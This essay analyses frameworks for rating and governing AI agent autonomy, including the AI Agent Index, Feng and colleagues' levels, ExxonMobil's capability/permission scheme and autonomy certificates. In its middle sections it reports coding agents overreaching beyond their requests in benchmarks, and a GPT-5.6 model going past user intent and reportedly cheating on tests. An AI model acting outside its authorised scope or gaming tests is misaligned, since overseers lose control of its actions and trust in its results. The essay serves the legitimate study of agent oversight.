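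Seven of the authors recorded 45 pieces of information about each product, including its autonomy level. They used public documents and demonstrations, and opened accounts to explore the products where they could, but they ran no experiments. For agent-building platforms, they assessed the most capable version a customer could readily set up. The ratings therefore mostly describe how much autonomy a product permits, and for these platforms they lean towards the maximum. They cover the products as of 31 December 2025.

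The accuracy checks were reasonable but limited. At least one other author reviewed each entry, and reviewers found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 entries. But reviewing a colleague's rating is easier than producing one, so this low figure does not show that two people working separately would choose the same level. Staufer and colleagues also gave the developers four weeks to suggest corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

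The summary on the AI Agent Index website gives a range of levels for each of three kinds of product, though the ratings of individual products don't fit these ranges neatly. Chat agents are at Levels 1 to 3, and browser agents, which operate websites for their users, are at Levels 4 to 5. Enterprise agents, which carry out business tasks, are at Levels 1 to 2 while a customer designs them and Levels 3 to 5 once they are running.

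| Product and developer | Kind | Autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Chat | 1–2 |
| Gemini (Google) | Chat | 1–2 |
| ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI) | Chat | 2–4 |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Chat | 1–4 |
| Comet (Perplexity) | Browser | 4–5 |
| Copilot Agents (Microsoft) | Enterprise | 1–2 in design, 2–4 in use |
| Breeze Agents (HubSpot) | Enterprise | 1–3 in design, 5 when triggered automatically |

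Two of the four chat products in the table exceed the range of 1 to 3 for chat agents. That range fits ordinary assistants, which do one set of actions and then wait for the next message. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT* entry explains that users tend to give ChatGPT narrow tasks and have to plan anything more complicated themselves over several messages, and the *Gemini* entry gives the same reasons. ChatGPT Agent also has a chat window, but it can use websites on its own, so its interface is a poor guide to its autonomy.

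Browser agents also differ in how much they involve their users. Staufer and colleagues name two, Comet and Browser Use, that give users no easy way to intervene once the work has started. Others, such as ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon, have a "watch mode" in which the user supervises critical actions as they happen.

The ratings of enterprise products contain a smaller inconsistency. The paper lists Microsoft's Copilot Studio, the tool for building Copilot Agents, among platforms whose agents often run at Levels 3 to 5. The AI Agent Index's *Copilot Agents* entry puts the finished agents at Levels 2 to 4, partly because users can continue an agent's work inside Microsoft's applications. Under the framework's test, this ability to take over the work is a reason to include Level 2.

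The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page also lists rising autonomy among its key findings. The ratings are weak evidence of a rise, because they describe the products on a single date and the previous edition chose its products by different criteria.

### Why one product can have several levels

A rating such as "Levels 2 to 4" can mean different things. For Claude Code, which the AI Agent Index rates 1 to 4, the range covers different settings. The index's *Claude Code* entry compares plan mode, at the bottom of the range, to a simple chatbot, and full auto-approval accounts for the top. The user chooses between these settings, so a single session might need only one level.

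ChatGPT Agent can combine several levels in one session. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the user can take over and then hand control back, which is typical of Level 2. The agent can also ask for feedback, as at Level 3. If the user does not reply, it can sometimes go ahead anyway, which the raters count as Level 4. Users' experiences of the same task on the same settings would therefore differ greatly depending on whether they stay to answer the agent's questions.

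The controls available to a user do not reliably show how autonomous an agent is. For example, a user who could take over from ChatGPT Agent but never does has a collaborator's controls but acts more like an approver or an observer. Feng and colleagues list controls and typical behaviour for each level but do not explain how to choose a level when the two conflict.

Comet's range reflects the raters' uncertainty. They never saw it ask for approval, and the AI Agent Index's *Comet* entry says they could not tell whether it was at Level 4 or Level 5. An agent that asks only before rare, consequential actions looks the same as one that never asks, until a task requires such an action. More testing could settle the question for Comet, but it could not place Claude Code at a single level, because Claude Code has several settings.

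For enterprise products, the two ranges describe different activities, often done by different people. An employee who sets up a Breeze agent works closely with the design tool, but a database change can later trigger the agent with nobody present, so an average of the two stages would not accurately describe either.

An agent at a high level may also lack the controls that the framework calls for. Feng and colleagues consider an emergency off-switch essential at Level 5, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent in four products, including Breeze, all of which can run autonomously. A switch may exist without appearing in public documents. On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. For many enterprise agents, it is also unclear from public information whether anyone can monitor an individual run, so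 a user in the "observer" role may be unable to see what the agent is doing.

Ratings go out of date when companies change their settings. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would review each action in place of the user, by default, for individual and team subscribers. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude then looks for another way to do the task. Under the five levels, this change raises the agent's autonomy because the user is less involved. The check does not count as a user because it did not make the original request, so the levels do not reflect the oversight it provides.

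Claude Code could still range from Level 1 to Level 4 after this change, as long as users can still choose plan mode or full automatic approval. The change affects the default level, where people start if they never open the settings. A company deciding whether to give Claude Code to its staff would need to know both the default level and the highest level an employee could switch on.

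## The argument that autonomy is separate from capability

Anthropic could change Claude Code's default because the default is a setting, and its customers can still pick another one. Feng and colleagues argue that AI agents in general leave developers this kind of choice, so autonomy need not be "an inevitable consequence of increasing agent capability". Feng and colleagues do not list their premises, but the argument relies on four claims:

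1. Autonomy is the extent to which designers intend an agent to operate without its user.
2. Designers can vary that extent while the agent's capability stays the same.
3. Differences in product design change how autonomously agents work in real use.
4. Designers can make the level they choose hold once the agent is running.

The first two claims are enough to make autonomy separable from capability in principle, and the other two determine whether a designer's choice of autonomy level matters. If users worked around every setting, or agents ignored it, that choice would have little effect on how autonomously the agents acted.

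### Autonomy as designed independence

Feng and colleagues adapt their definition from robotics, where autonomy usually means the ability to operate without a human operator for a long time. They define autonomy by how a machine is intended to operate instead of by its ability. A robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on every rug counts as less autonomous under the robotics definition than one that doesn't, but the two are equally autonomous under Feng and colleagues' definition if both manufacturers meant the owner to switch the machine on and leave the house.

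One objection is that the argument succeeds by defining autonomy in terms of what designers intend. Designers can change their intentions without changing the model, but someone who counts planning or recovering from mistakes as part of autonomy means something different by the word.

Definitions that tie autonomy to capability are common. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. One of their examples is a scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, on which a system has "restricted" autonomy if it can carry out a single automated task and "partial" autonomy if it can carry out a range of them. A better model can rank higher on this scale without anyone changing a setting. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) follows Bradshaw and colleagues in making autonomy depend on self-directedness, self-sufficiency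 and the deployment context. By that definition, an agent's autonomy depends partly on its designers' choices and partly on its capability. Even so, the study's experimental scenarios vary autonomy while keeping the agent's effectiveness, generality and goals the same.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also uses the narrower meaning, defining autonomy as how independently an agent acts without human intervention. An agent with low autonomy pauses often for approval. A separate term, "action space", covers the agent's tools and permissions. This definition of autonomy is close to Feng and colleagues', but it describes how the agent acts rather than how its designers intend it to act.

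The narrow definition is also useful because a company needs to know whether an agent could process a week's invoices alone and whether anyone has set it up to do so. If one word covers both, the company has no simple way to describe an agent that could do the work alone but has to ask first.

The objection is right, however, that a definition cannot establish a fact about agents. The argument can meet this objection by replacing the disputed word "autonomy" throughout with "how far the design lets the agent work without its user". Evidence could still confirm or refute the other three claims, which are that designers can vary this, that it affects real use, and that it holds when the agent is running.

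Feng and colleagues depart from their own definition of autonomy when they propose a test for it. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then gets more and more help from a user until its success rate passes a threshold. The less help it needs to pass, the higher its level. Suppose the threshold is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 60% of the tasks alone and 85% when a user approves or rejects its proposals. The test puts it at Level 4. If the developer then installs a better model that succeeds on 82% of the tasks alone, the agent moves to Level 5, even though its instructions and approval prompts have not changed. The test measures how much help an agent needs, which is a matter of capability, while their definition concerns how much user involvement its designers intend, which may be far more than the agent needs.

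### Varying the level while capability stays fixed

Ordinary workplaces support the second claim. An accountant who can pay large invoices correctly every time may still need a manager's signature on any payment above £10,000. The rule guards against fraud and makes the manager share responsibility, and both reasons apply however good the accountant is. If the company raised the limit to £50,000, the accountant would have more autonomy but the same skills.

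Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, reason the same way about agents in public administration. They write that low autonomy "is not a deficiency", because in high-stakes work it is often a deliberate way to keep a person accountable. One of their example designs, a "supertool", can update official records or send formal notices, but a person has to trigger every step.

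These examples all involve limiting a capable worker's autonomy. The main objection to the second claim is that designers have much less freedom to extend autonomy to a less capable agent, because there is no use in leaving an agent alone with a task it cannot finish alone.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and any error that nobody corrects spoils the result. Its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is

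0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

Working alone, the agent fails nearly two times in three. If a person checks each step and corrects the mistakes, it almost always succeeds. An agent that gets 99.9% of steps right has about a 90% chance of finishing the same task alone. The developer can remove the checks from either agent, but for many purposes only the more accurate one would be worth running without them.

Morris and colleagues mean this when they say that progress in capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) similarly holds that capability should inform how much autonomy an organisation allows but not determine it.

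Safin and Balta also expect a stronger model to widen the choice of how much autonomy to give an agent, because a task that needs a person's approval with a weak model may be safe without it once a stronger model makes few enough errors. They describe a public organisation that uses an agent to sort incoming documents, emails and receipts and send each to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every classification before the agent sent the item on. As the classifier became more accurate, they left this step out, and the agent now refers an item to an expert only when the classifier's confidence is low. The designers could have kept the expert's confirmation at any level of accuracy, so the agent's autonomy was still a choice, but they made that choice because of the classifier's accuracy.

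Defenders of the second claim can reply that a weak agent may run unsupervised if its task is narrow enough. In another of Safin and Balta's example designs, an agent scans new legislation and posts summaries on an internal dashboard, but cannot change any record. Errors do not build up because the summaries are independent. The 1% error rate that spoiled most attempts at the 100-step task would here leave about 99 of every 100 summaries correct, and a reader who spots the bad one loses a few minutes.

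The reply shows that high autonomy does not require high capability, but it does not fully answer the objection because it changes the task and, in this example, the agent's tools. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, kept the request and the tools the same when they described one agent at five levels of autonomy. For any one task, designers can choose the level of autonomy only up to the highest level that the agent's capability makes worth choosing. Safin and Balta therefore call autonomy and agency "coupled", meaning that the less a person can correct an agent's errors, the less the agent should be able to reach.

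Feng and colleagues point out that powerful models make agents more effective at every level of autonomy. A stronger model gives an operator better search suggestions and a consultant better-timed questions. A better model therefore does not naturally belong at a higher level, and a company whose agent improves could use the improvement to get higher-quality work under the same supervision instead of reducing supervision.

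Designers may also have difficulty at the lower levels. They can always require a person's approval, but approval means little if that person cannot follow the proof or code the agent proposes.

### Evidence from Claude Code, chat and Cowork

Feng and colleagues' five versions of one agent are sketches, so they are not evidence that product design makes a difference in practice. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use its Claude models, provides better evidence. It compares sessions in Claude Code with conversations in Claude's chat products and in Cowork, an Anthropic product in which Claude can also work alone for long periods.

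The study rates how much autonomy Claude had to make its own decisions in each conversation, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"). Websites, games and presentations involve many choices, so they score higher than calculations and translations, where the request largely determines the answer. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. It was higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output, and by 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets.

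Anthropic attributes about a third of the gap between Claude Code and chat and Cowork to people making different things, and about two thirds to people delegating more of the same tasks in Claude Code. Its clearest example of greater delegation is blog posts and articles. The requests are similar, but the median conversation in chat and Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt.

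Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. People may delegate more to capable models, which could explain the gap even if product design had no effect. Anthropic therefore compared conversations that used the same model. Among those on Sonnet, a less capable line, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

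The direction of this result is believable, but its size is uncertain. A gap of 0.37 points is about 9% of the distance from "none" to "extreme". The Sonnet comparison accounts only for the choice of model, and the two-thirds estimate accounts only for the mix of tasks. If a third of the Sonnet gap also came from the mix of tasks, about 0.17 points would remain.

Self-selection is a larger problem. People choose which product to open, and someone who wants to hand over a whole job is more likely to open Claude Code. Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users offers some evidence of this, since respondents who did more of their work in Claude Code also thought AI could do more of their job. Anthropic notes that delegating may teach people what AI can do, or that people who already believe in its ability may be more willing to delegate. If the second explanation is right, differences between users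 account for some of the gap between products. Randomly assigning people to products would separate the effect of the product from those differences.

The grading is also open to doubt. Anthropic (2026) explained in the January edition of the index that it produces such measures by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. A consistent error would have little effect on a comparison, since it would raise or lower both scores. But transcripts from Claude Code have longer runs of commands between human messages, and the grader may treat those runs themselves as a sign of autonomy. The transcripts also leave out anything the user does elsewhere, such as reading the code carefully the next morning. Counts of human prompts are harder to dispute because they need less judgement, but one long, detailed prompt can leave an agent less freedom than several vague ones.

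A more serious weakness for the argument about capability is that the comparison keeps the model the same but not the agent's capability, which also depends on the scaffold and tools. Sonnet in Claude Code can read a whole project, run its code and correct its own mistakes. In a plain chat window, it may have to wait for the user to paste in each file and error message. Users may delegate more in Claude Code partly because the agent can do more there. The comparison therefore supports the claim that product design affects autonomy, but it cannot separate the effect of the approval settings from that of the tools.

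Experiments on coding agents avoid self-selection because researchers assign the tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless requests to four agent products and recorded how often each agent acted outside the request's scope. This is a narrow measure of exercised autonomy, because the user never authorised those actions. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, went out of scope in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands and 27.7% in Claude Code. The researchers attribute the difference to permissions, since OpenHands asks before continuing and the other products are more permissive.

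A follow-up benchmark, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on that explanation. It ran 10,000 tests on four products and five models. The product accounted for 56% of the explained variation in overreach, the model for 21%, and particular pairings of product and model for the remaining 23%. But OpenHands, the most restrained product in the first benchmark, was the least restrained in the second, with an overreach rate of 42.8% on Sonnet 4.6.

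The second benchmark looked for overreach more aggressively by concentrating on the scenarios most likely to produce it, adding pressure to the requests, and counting every file that unexpectedly appeared or disappeared. Its rates therefore do not describe everyday use. In both studies, the product made a large difference to overreach, larger than the model did. But the studies differ on which products restrain an agent, so designers cannot rely on either one as a guide to what to copy.

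### Making the chosen level hold

A designer can use the scaffold's approval prompt to make an agent ask before every command, whichever model it runs on. Safin and Balta call this kind of fixed pause a checkpoint. They similarly recommend tools that reject any request outside set limits, even if the model tries to exceed them. For example, an agent that sorts documents might use a records system that blocks every change except a new classification.

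Safin and Balta contrast checkpoints with escalation, in which the agent decides when to stop. It might stop because its confidence is low, its instructions conflict, or the situation is outside its remit. Escalation spares people from approving routine steps, but it works only as well as the agent's judgement.

The middle levels of Feng and colleagues' scale depend heavily on escalation. A Level 3 agent has to notice when its user knows something helpful, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise a consequential action. Designers can turn some of this into fixed rules, such as requiring approval for every payment, but they cannot list every consequential action in advance because consequences depend on circumstances. Deleting a file is trivial if there is another copy but may be disastrous otherwise. A scaffold can easily require approval for every action or for none, but many of the most useful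 settings lie between the two.

Employers face the same difficulty. The company with the £10,000 limit also expects its accountant to raise anything odd about a smaller payment. If a less cautious accountant takes over, the manager will hear about fewer odd payments, although the written rules have not changed. When a developer replaces the model inside an agent, the new model may likewise differ in when it asks, stops or goes ahead, because those habits come largely from training.

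OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's testing and safety, shows how much of this behaviour comes from training. OpenAI trained the model to follow a general policy on high-risk actions, along with any confirmation policy that a company building an agent writes into its instructions. For example, the company can tell the agent to ask before sending an email. That instruction works because the model was trained to follow it, whereas a checkpoint would work without that training.

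OpenAI has also moved some caution from the instructions into the model. It gave earlier models extra warnings to stop them overwriting users' work, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid this without the warnings, while also trying to improve its autonomy. One of its tests checks whether agents ask for confirmation when the task is already clear, which OpenAI treats as avoiding the work. Decisions like these affect every product that uses the model, including products whose designers had no part in those decisions.

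The card also reports a test in which only the model changed. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol continue its own staff's coding tasks from the same points in the records. The newer model more often went beyond what the user intended. OpenAI explains that the model can be too persistent and tends to treat an action as allowed unless it is clearly prohibited. Instructions that stress persistence can make this worse.

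Because both models continued the same tasks, differences in users or settings can't explain the result. The test was limited, though, because another model simulated the tools' responses. A grader trying to tell real continuations from simulated ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 42% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the imitations were perfect. The behaviour was also rare. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that even the most frequent kind appeared in only about 0.25% of tasks. Still, a team that moved from the older model to the newer one with the same settings would have had an agent that occasionally went ahead where the old one would have stopped, so the agent's exercised autonomy would have risen without the team deciding to raise it.

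OpenAI's next major release, GPT-6 Astra, suggests that agents need not overreach more as they become more capable. Astra was then the most capable model OpenAI had broadly released, and its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that it stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also tested whether models would exceed their scope when a task was difficult or impossible. Sol, without the safeguards it has in ordinary use, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

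Capability rose with both releases, while overreach rose with the first and fell with the second. Two releases from one company are limited evidence, but they suggest that overreach depends on how a developer trains a model and does not simply increase with capability. This supports the case for separating autonomy from capability. It also weakens the claim that designers can keep a system at a chosen level of autonomy, at least for designers who buy their models from someone else. They can choose a model version, but they also get whatever tendency to overreach it has.

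The effect of those habits seems to depend on the product. In the first benchmark by Qu and colleagues, changing the model inside Claude Code changed the rate of overreach by as much as 15.9 percentage points. The same three models showed no significant difference inside Gemini CLI, another coding agent. A designer therefore cannot test a model in one product and assume it will behave the same way in another.

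Designers can also write down what an agent may touch. In a set of 76 scenarios, one model in Claude Code went out of scope 17.1% of the time, but never did so when the request stated what the user had authorised. The effect was only 2.6 percentage points across a broader set of scenarios in which the researchers also varied the wording and the files. Qu and colleagues suspect that agents match their actions to the text of such a statement and stop working out the limits themselves. If so, a written limit may give little protection in situations its author did not foresee.

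The fourth claim is therefore true of limits that a scaffold or tool enforces, but only partly true of limits that depend on the model's judgement. Feng and colleagues' account partly allows for this, because it counts constraints on the model among the ways developers shape an agent's behaviour. A company that trains its own models can also design a habit of asking into them, although training does not always produce the intended habit.

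An approval prompt that the user can switch on or off is enough to show that autonomy is separable from capability in principle, even without full control over autonomy. Capability may limit which levels of autonomy are worth using, but designers can still choose a lower one. However, the documents agency left out its expert's confirmation because the classifier had improved, and the argument gives other organisations no reason to decide differently.

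## Authorisation levels, autonomy certificates and how to test them

An organisation can prevent a more capable model from automatically gaining more autonomy by making authorisation a separate step with its own criteria. Haining Zheng and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil set out a procedure for this in *Separating Capability from Permission*. Reviewers give each system a capability level, from C1 to C5, for what it can do, and an allowed autonomy level, from A1 to A5, for what it may do in a particular deployment.

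### Two ratings for one system

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what the organisation lets it do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns or reason simply when someone calls it | Carry out one small task each time a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help people decide | Give advice, while people decide and act |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person has defined | Carry out multi-step work under supervision, with approval, a way to undo actions, or other mitigation |
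| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each action, even if some actions are irreversible |
| 5 | Run a whole operation, monitor it and adapt | Make and carry out decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

A request to "analyze this dataset" needs a C3 system, while "build a market analysis report" needs C4, because the system has to work out which data and analyses the report requires. The allowed levels depend instead on how much accountability the organisation is willing to accept. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

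Their flowchart starts with the capability rating, which caps the allowed level at the same number, so a C3 system can have at most A3. Reviewers then ask "Is the risk acceptable?", considering the possible harm, whether people could reverse it, and who would answer for it. If the risk is too high, they consider lower levels, down to A1. A system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign before deployment. ExxonMobil assesses this risk with the questionnaires it already uses for other AI projects.

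The cap makes sense for open-ended work, since a system that cannot plan should not be left to pursue a goal, but it fits simple systems less well. An image classifier that removes blurred photographs from an archive every night has C1 ability, so the cap would require a person to start each run, with no obvious benefit. Zheng and colleagues themselves write that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly limited scope, which is hard to reconcile with the cap.

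The capability levels also describe kinds of ability and don't measure reliability. An agent that can plan open-ended work but gets a third of it wrong could still be C4, so the risk assessment has to account for error rates.

Zheng and colleagues apply the procedure to a system of agents that repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. When an engineer asks it to find and fix the gaps, a supervising agent passes the request to one specialist agent that finds the gaps, another that reads the logs for the cause, and a third that starts a job to fill in the missing data. Each specialist is C3 on its own, but together they turn a goal into a sequence of steps, so the combined system is C4.

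The cap would allow A4, but the system runs at A3 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt the data that other systems rely on, or lower its quality without anyone noticing. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can reverse them. A2 would also work, with the agent recommending repairs and people making them. The organisation could move between A2 and A3 as its confidence and its tools for undoing mistakes change, without re-rating the agent's capability.

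Part of the case for A3 is that the repairs are reversible and people can check the data against an independent record. But people can only reverse damage they notice, and Zheng and colleagues name silent damage as one of the dangers. Approval before the job starts probably does more to prevent such damage than being able to undo the job afterwards.

Their other example is a system that advises oil-field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 written reports a year. It is C3 but runs at A2, because there is no independent record for checking its conclusions and engineers cannot undo a wrong choice of equipment size once the equipment is in the well. Zheng and colleagues suggest that parts of this work could move to A3 as automatic checks improve, even if the system's capability stays at C3.

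Both cases come from the company that designed the procedure. They show that an organisation can hold an agent below its cap, but they don't show that different reviewers would choose the same level. Zheng and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Approval and reversibility

A3 treats approval and reversibility as alternative safeguards. Safin and Balta, writing about regulated settings such as public administration, assign them to different dimensions. They place the need for a person's approval under autonomy, and reversibility under agency because it depends on the action and the tool. For example, a manager's approval does not make a mistaken payment easier to recover.

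One proposed scale of agency has five levels. At Level 1, an agent works only with the text it receives. At Level 2 it can use safe local tools, and at Level 3 it can read outside sources. At Level 4 it can make changes that are easy to undo, such as saving a draft. At Level 5 it can make changes that are hard to undo, such as submitting a final application or paying a bill.

A designer can therefore make an agent safer without changing its autonomy. Suppose an agent updates addresses in a register of people who receive benefits. If it writes each change to a provisional record, staff can discard a wrong address before it reaches the official register. Safin and Balta call this "write staging", and it lowers the agent's agency from Level 5 to Level 4. But if a member of staff must confirm each change before it becomes official, staging reintroduces approval. If the change takes effect automatically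 after a day, staging only gives people time to notice a mistake.

Reversibility can also be hard to judge. Safin and Balta rate the emails sent by their document-sorting agent as reversible, partly because recipients can correct errors. A recipient can forward a misdirected receipt to the right department, but will already have seen the personal details in it.

Giving a whole system a single level hides such differences between actions. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI for running computer services, sets the level by the strongest action a system takes without a new human decision. An agent that chooses its own diagnostic queries is more capable than one that follows a list, but that gives it no authority to change anything.

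*AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) gives each action its own conditions. Its levels only summarise what the organisation has authorised and are explicitly not capability scores. In its fictional example, a banking assistant can read accounts and prepare payments freely, but the client must approve every payment. Each approval covers the exact payee, amount, currency and date, and the bank rejects the payment if the payee changes afterwards, so the agent can't get approval for one action and carry out another.

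### Autonomy certificates

Under ExxonMobil's procedure, an organisation authorises its own agents. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body should do something similar by issuing autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level, on their scale of user roles, at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

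To obtain an autonomy certificate, a developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument that the agent will operate at a stated level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. The issuer would run private tests to check the autonomy case, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

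Feng and colleagues think certificates would help testers decide what to focus on. Testers could concentrate on long-term planning for an agent at Level 4 or 5, and on when and how the agent asks its user for feedback at Level 2 or 3.

A change to the agent's specifications or environment could invalidate its certificate. For example, if a developer adds a tool that can alter a database, the agent may need approval in new situations. Moving the agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard creates new tasks for it and its user to divide. The developer would have to resubmit the agent and its case, although the issuer could review minor changes faster.

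This rule could be burdensome, because the specifications include prompts, which some developers change often. Zhang and Zhang (2026) propose a more selective rule in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*. A user's grant of authority to an agent lists the kinds of change after which it remains valid. Any other change suspends the grant before the agent's next consequential action.

They also point out that an authorisation can become unsuitable even when the agent has not changed. A coding agent that finishes its tests and starts releasing the software has the same model and tools, but its next mistake could affect every customer. A certificate tied only to specifications and environment might not reflect this increased risk.

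Certificates also face a difficulty that Feng and colleagues raise about company safety frameworks, some of which treat the ability to complete a dangerous task alone as a warning sign. In their example, a Level 5 agent can earn money on its own and a Level 4 agent cannot, so a framework may count the Level 4 agent as safer. But if the Level 4 agent needs only one simple approval from its user to succeed, the two are about equally risky, because a fraudster using the agent would give that approval.

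In the risk framework by Liu and colleagues, much can depend on that one approval. The assessor picks the agent's autonomy level without testing it. Level 5 always means high risk, while Levels 3 and 4 correspond to medium risk. If none of the agent's other scores is high, adding a single approval prompt could therefore lower its rating from high to medium. That may be right if the user examines the request carefully, but not if the user clicks "allow" from habit. A certificate that gives only a level would not distinguish these two cases.

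### The assisted evaluation

An issuer of autonomy certificates would need a way to test which level an agent belongs to. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user gives the agent increasing help over several rounds. The user, who can be a person or another AI, records the help given in each round, and testers use this record to assign the level.

The following figures are invented. The pass mark is still 80%, but this time approvals alone are not enough for the original model. The stronger model runs in the same interface.

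| Round | What the user may do | Success with original model | Success with stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 60% | 82% |
| 2 | Approve or refuse actions | 70% | Not needed |
| 3 | Also answer questions and give feedback | 85% | Not needed |

With the original model, the agent passes only when the user acts as a consultant, so it is at Level 3. With the stronger model and the same design, it is at Level 5.

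The rating therefore depends on capability. The test resembles the measure in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026), which defines autonomy as the most complex task an agent can reliably complete alone and calls this a "capability boundary". That measure allows no help and uses tasks of varying difficulty, while an assisted evaluation varies the help given on a fixed set of tasks. A better model would usually get a higher rating on both.

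The rating also depends on the pass mark. At 65%, the original agent would pass with approvals and be at Level 4. At 90%, it would fail all three rounds and need still more help. Small samples add uncertainty. With 50 tasks, the stronger agent's score of 82% would mean 41 successes, and two more failures would take it below 80%.

The best reply is that the test measures the minimum user involvement an agent needs to do acceptable work, while the certificate sets the minimum it must have. An issuer could certify the stronger agent for Level 3 at most, even though it can work acceptably at Level 5. Its developer would know that the agent can succeed without consulting the user, but could still require consultation for other reasons. On this reading, an assisted evaluation would suit the first step of ExxonMobil's procedure, where it would add the success rates that the C levels lack.

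This reply works when a developer is deciding which level to apply for. But Feng and colleagues also want issuers to verify developers' claims about an agent's level, and the test is poorly suited to that. A developer claiming Level 3 has to show that the agent will not operate above that level. A score of 82% without help shows that the agent can succeed alone, but it doesn't show whether the agent would proceed alone when a user is available to consult.

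The problem is clearer with a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action. If the testers switch off this requirement for the first round, the agent may pass and be rated Level 5, although its design gives the user constant control. If they leave the requirement on, the agent stops at its first question and fails the round. Feng and colleagues do not specify which setup the testers should use.

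The test can also underrate the autonomy of an agent that should ask for help but never does. If help is available only on request, such an agent gets none and may fail every round. It would then get a low autonomy rating, even though in ordinary use it would carry on without its user.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests the skill this agent lacks. Its tasks contain gaps that an agent can fill by asking a simulated human. The score combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant, with recall, the share of gaps that relevant questions resolve:

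Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four gaps, and an agent asks five questions. Three are relevant and resolve three of the gaps. Its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.75, and its Ask-F1 is about 0.67. An agent that asked fifty questions to get the same three answers would have a precision of 0.06. Used alongside an assisted evaluation, Ask-F1 could help testers distinguish an agent that fails because the work is too hard from one that fails because it does not ask.

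Another difficulty with adding help round by round is that help may not always improve the results. To save time, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the testers expect, then giving more help if the agent fails and less if it succeeds. But on the very complex work that they think could justify Level 5, an agent that fails might do better with less help.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) measures the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions and plots this share as *k* rises, rather than reducing the results to one level. A company could use the curve to see how much the completion rate rises with each additional intervention it allows. But the curve depends on both the agent's ability and the policy that determines when it needs a person, so it does not isolate autonomy either.

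Inspecting the code may be a more useful way to check a design. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score the code that connects a model to its tools, without running the agent. They score it on two attributes, the impact the agent can have and the oversight it receives. In the invented example, an inspector would presumably give the same rating before and after the change of model, because nothing else in the design changes.

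Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how an agent and its user interact. The objection is fair when the agent decides when to ask, because a new model may make it ask less often even if the code stays the same. An issuer could inspect the code to confirm the compulsory pauses, then test the optional ones by giving the agent a task it could finish alone and checking whether it waits when its questions go unanswered.

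### Letting an agent earn more autonomy

Test results can also determine how an agent's permissions change. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose that an agent should earn autonomy separately for each skill. It starts by observing, then drafts work for review, then produces work that takes effect once a person approves it, and finally works alone under monitoring. After the observation stage, each promotion requires a low and falling rate of human corrections and a person's recorded authorisation. Demotion is automatic if the agent's work gets worse.

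Read literally, the rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate could not fall. A more serious problem, which Weber and Taneja acknowledge, is that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend using periodic planted checks to monitor reviewers' engagement. Their small pilot measured the quality of the agent's output, so it gives no evidence about whether the promotion rule works.

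Other proposals require stronger evidence for more autonomy. *Soei* (2026) sets separate requirements for each level of a coding agent's autonomy, and automatically demotes the agent if, for example, a model upgrade worsens its results. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark at each level. If the pass mark for working alone were 95%, the stronger agent in the invented example would not reach Level 5 with its 82%.

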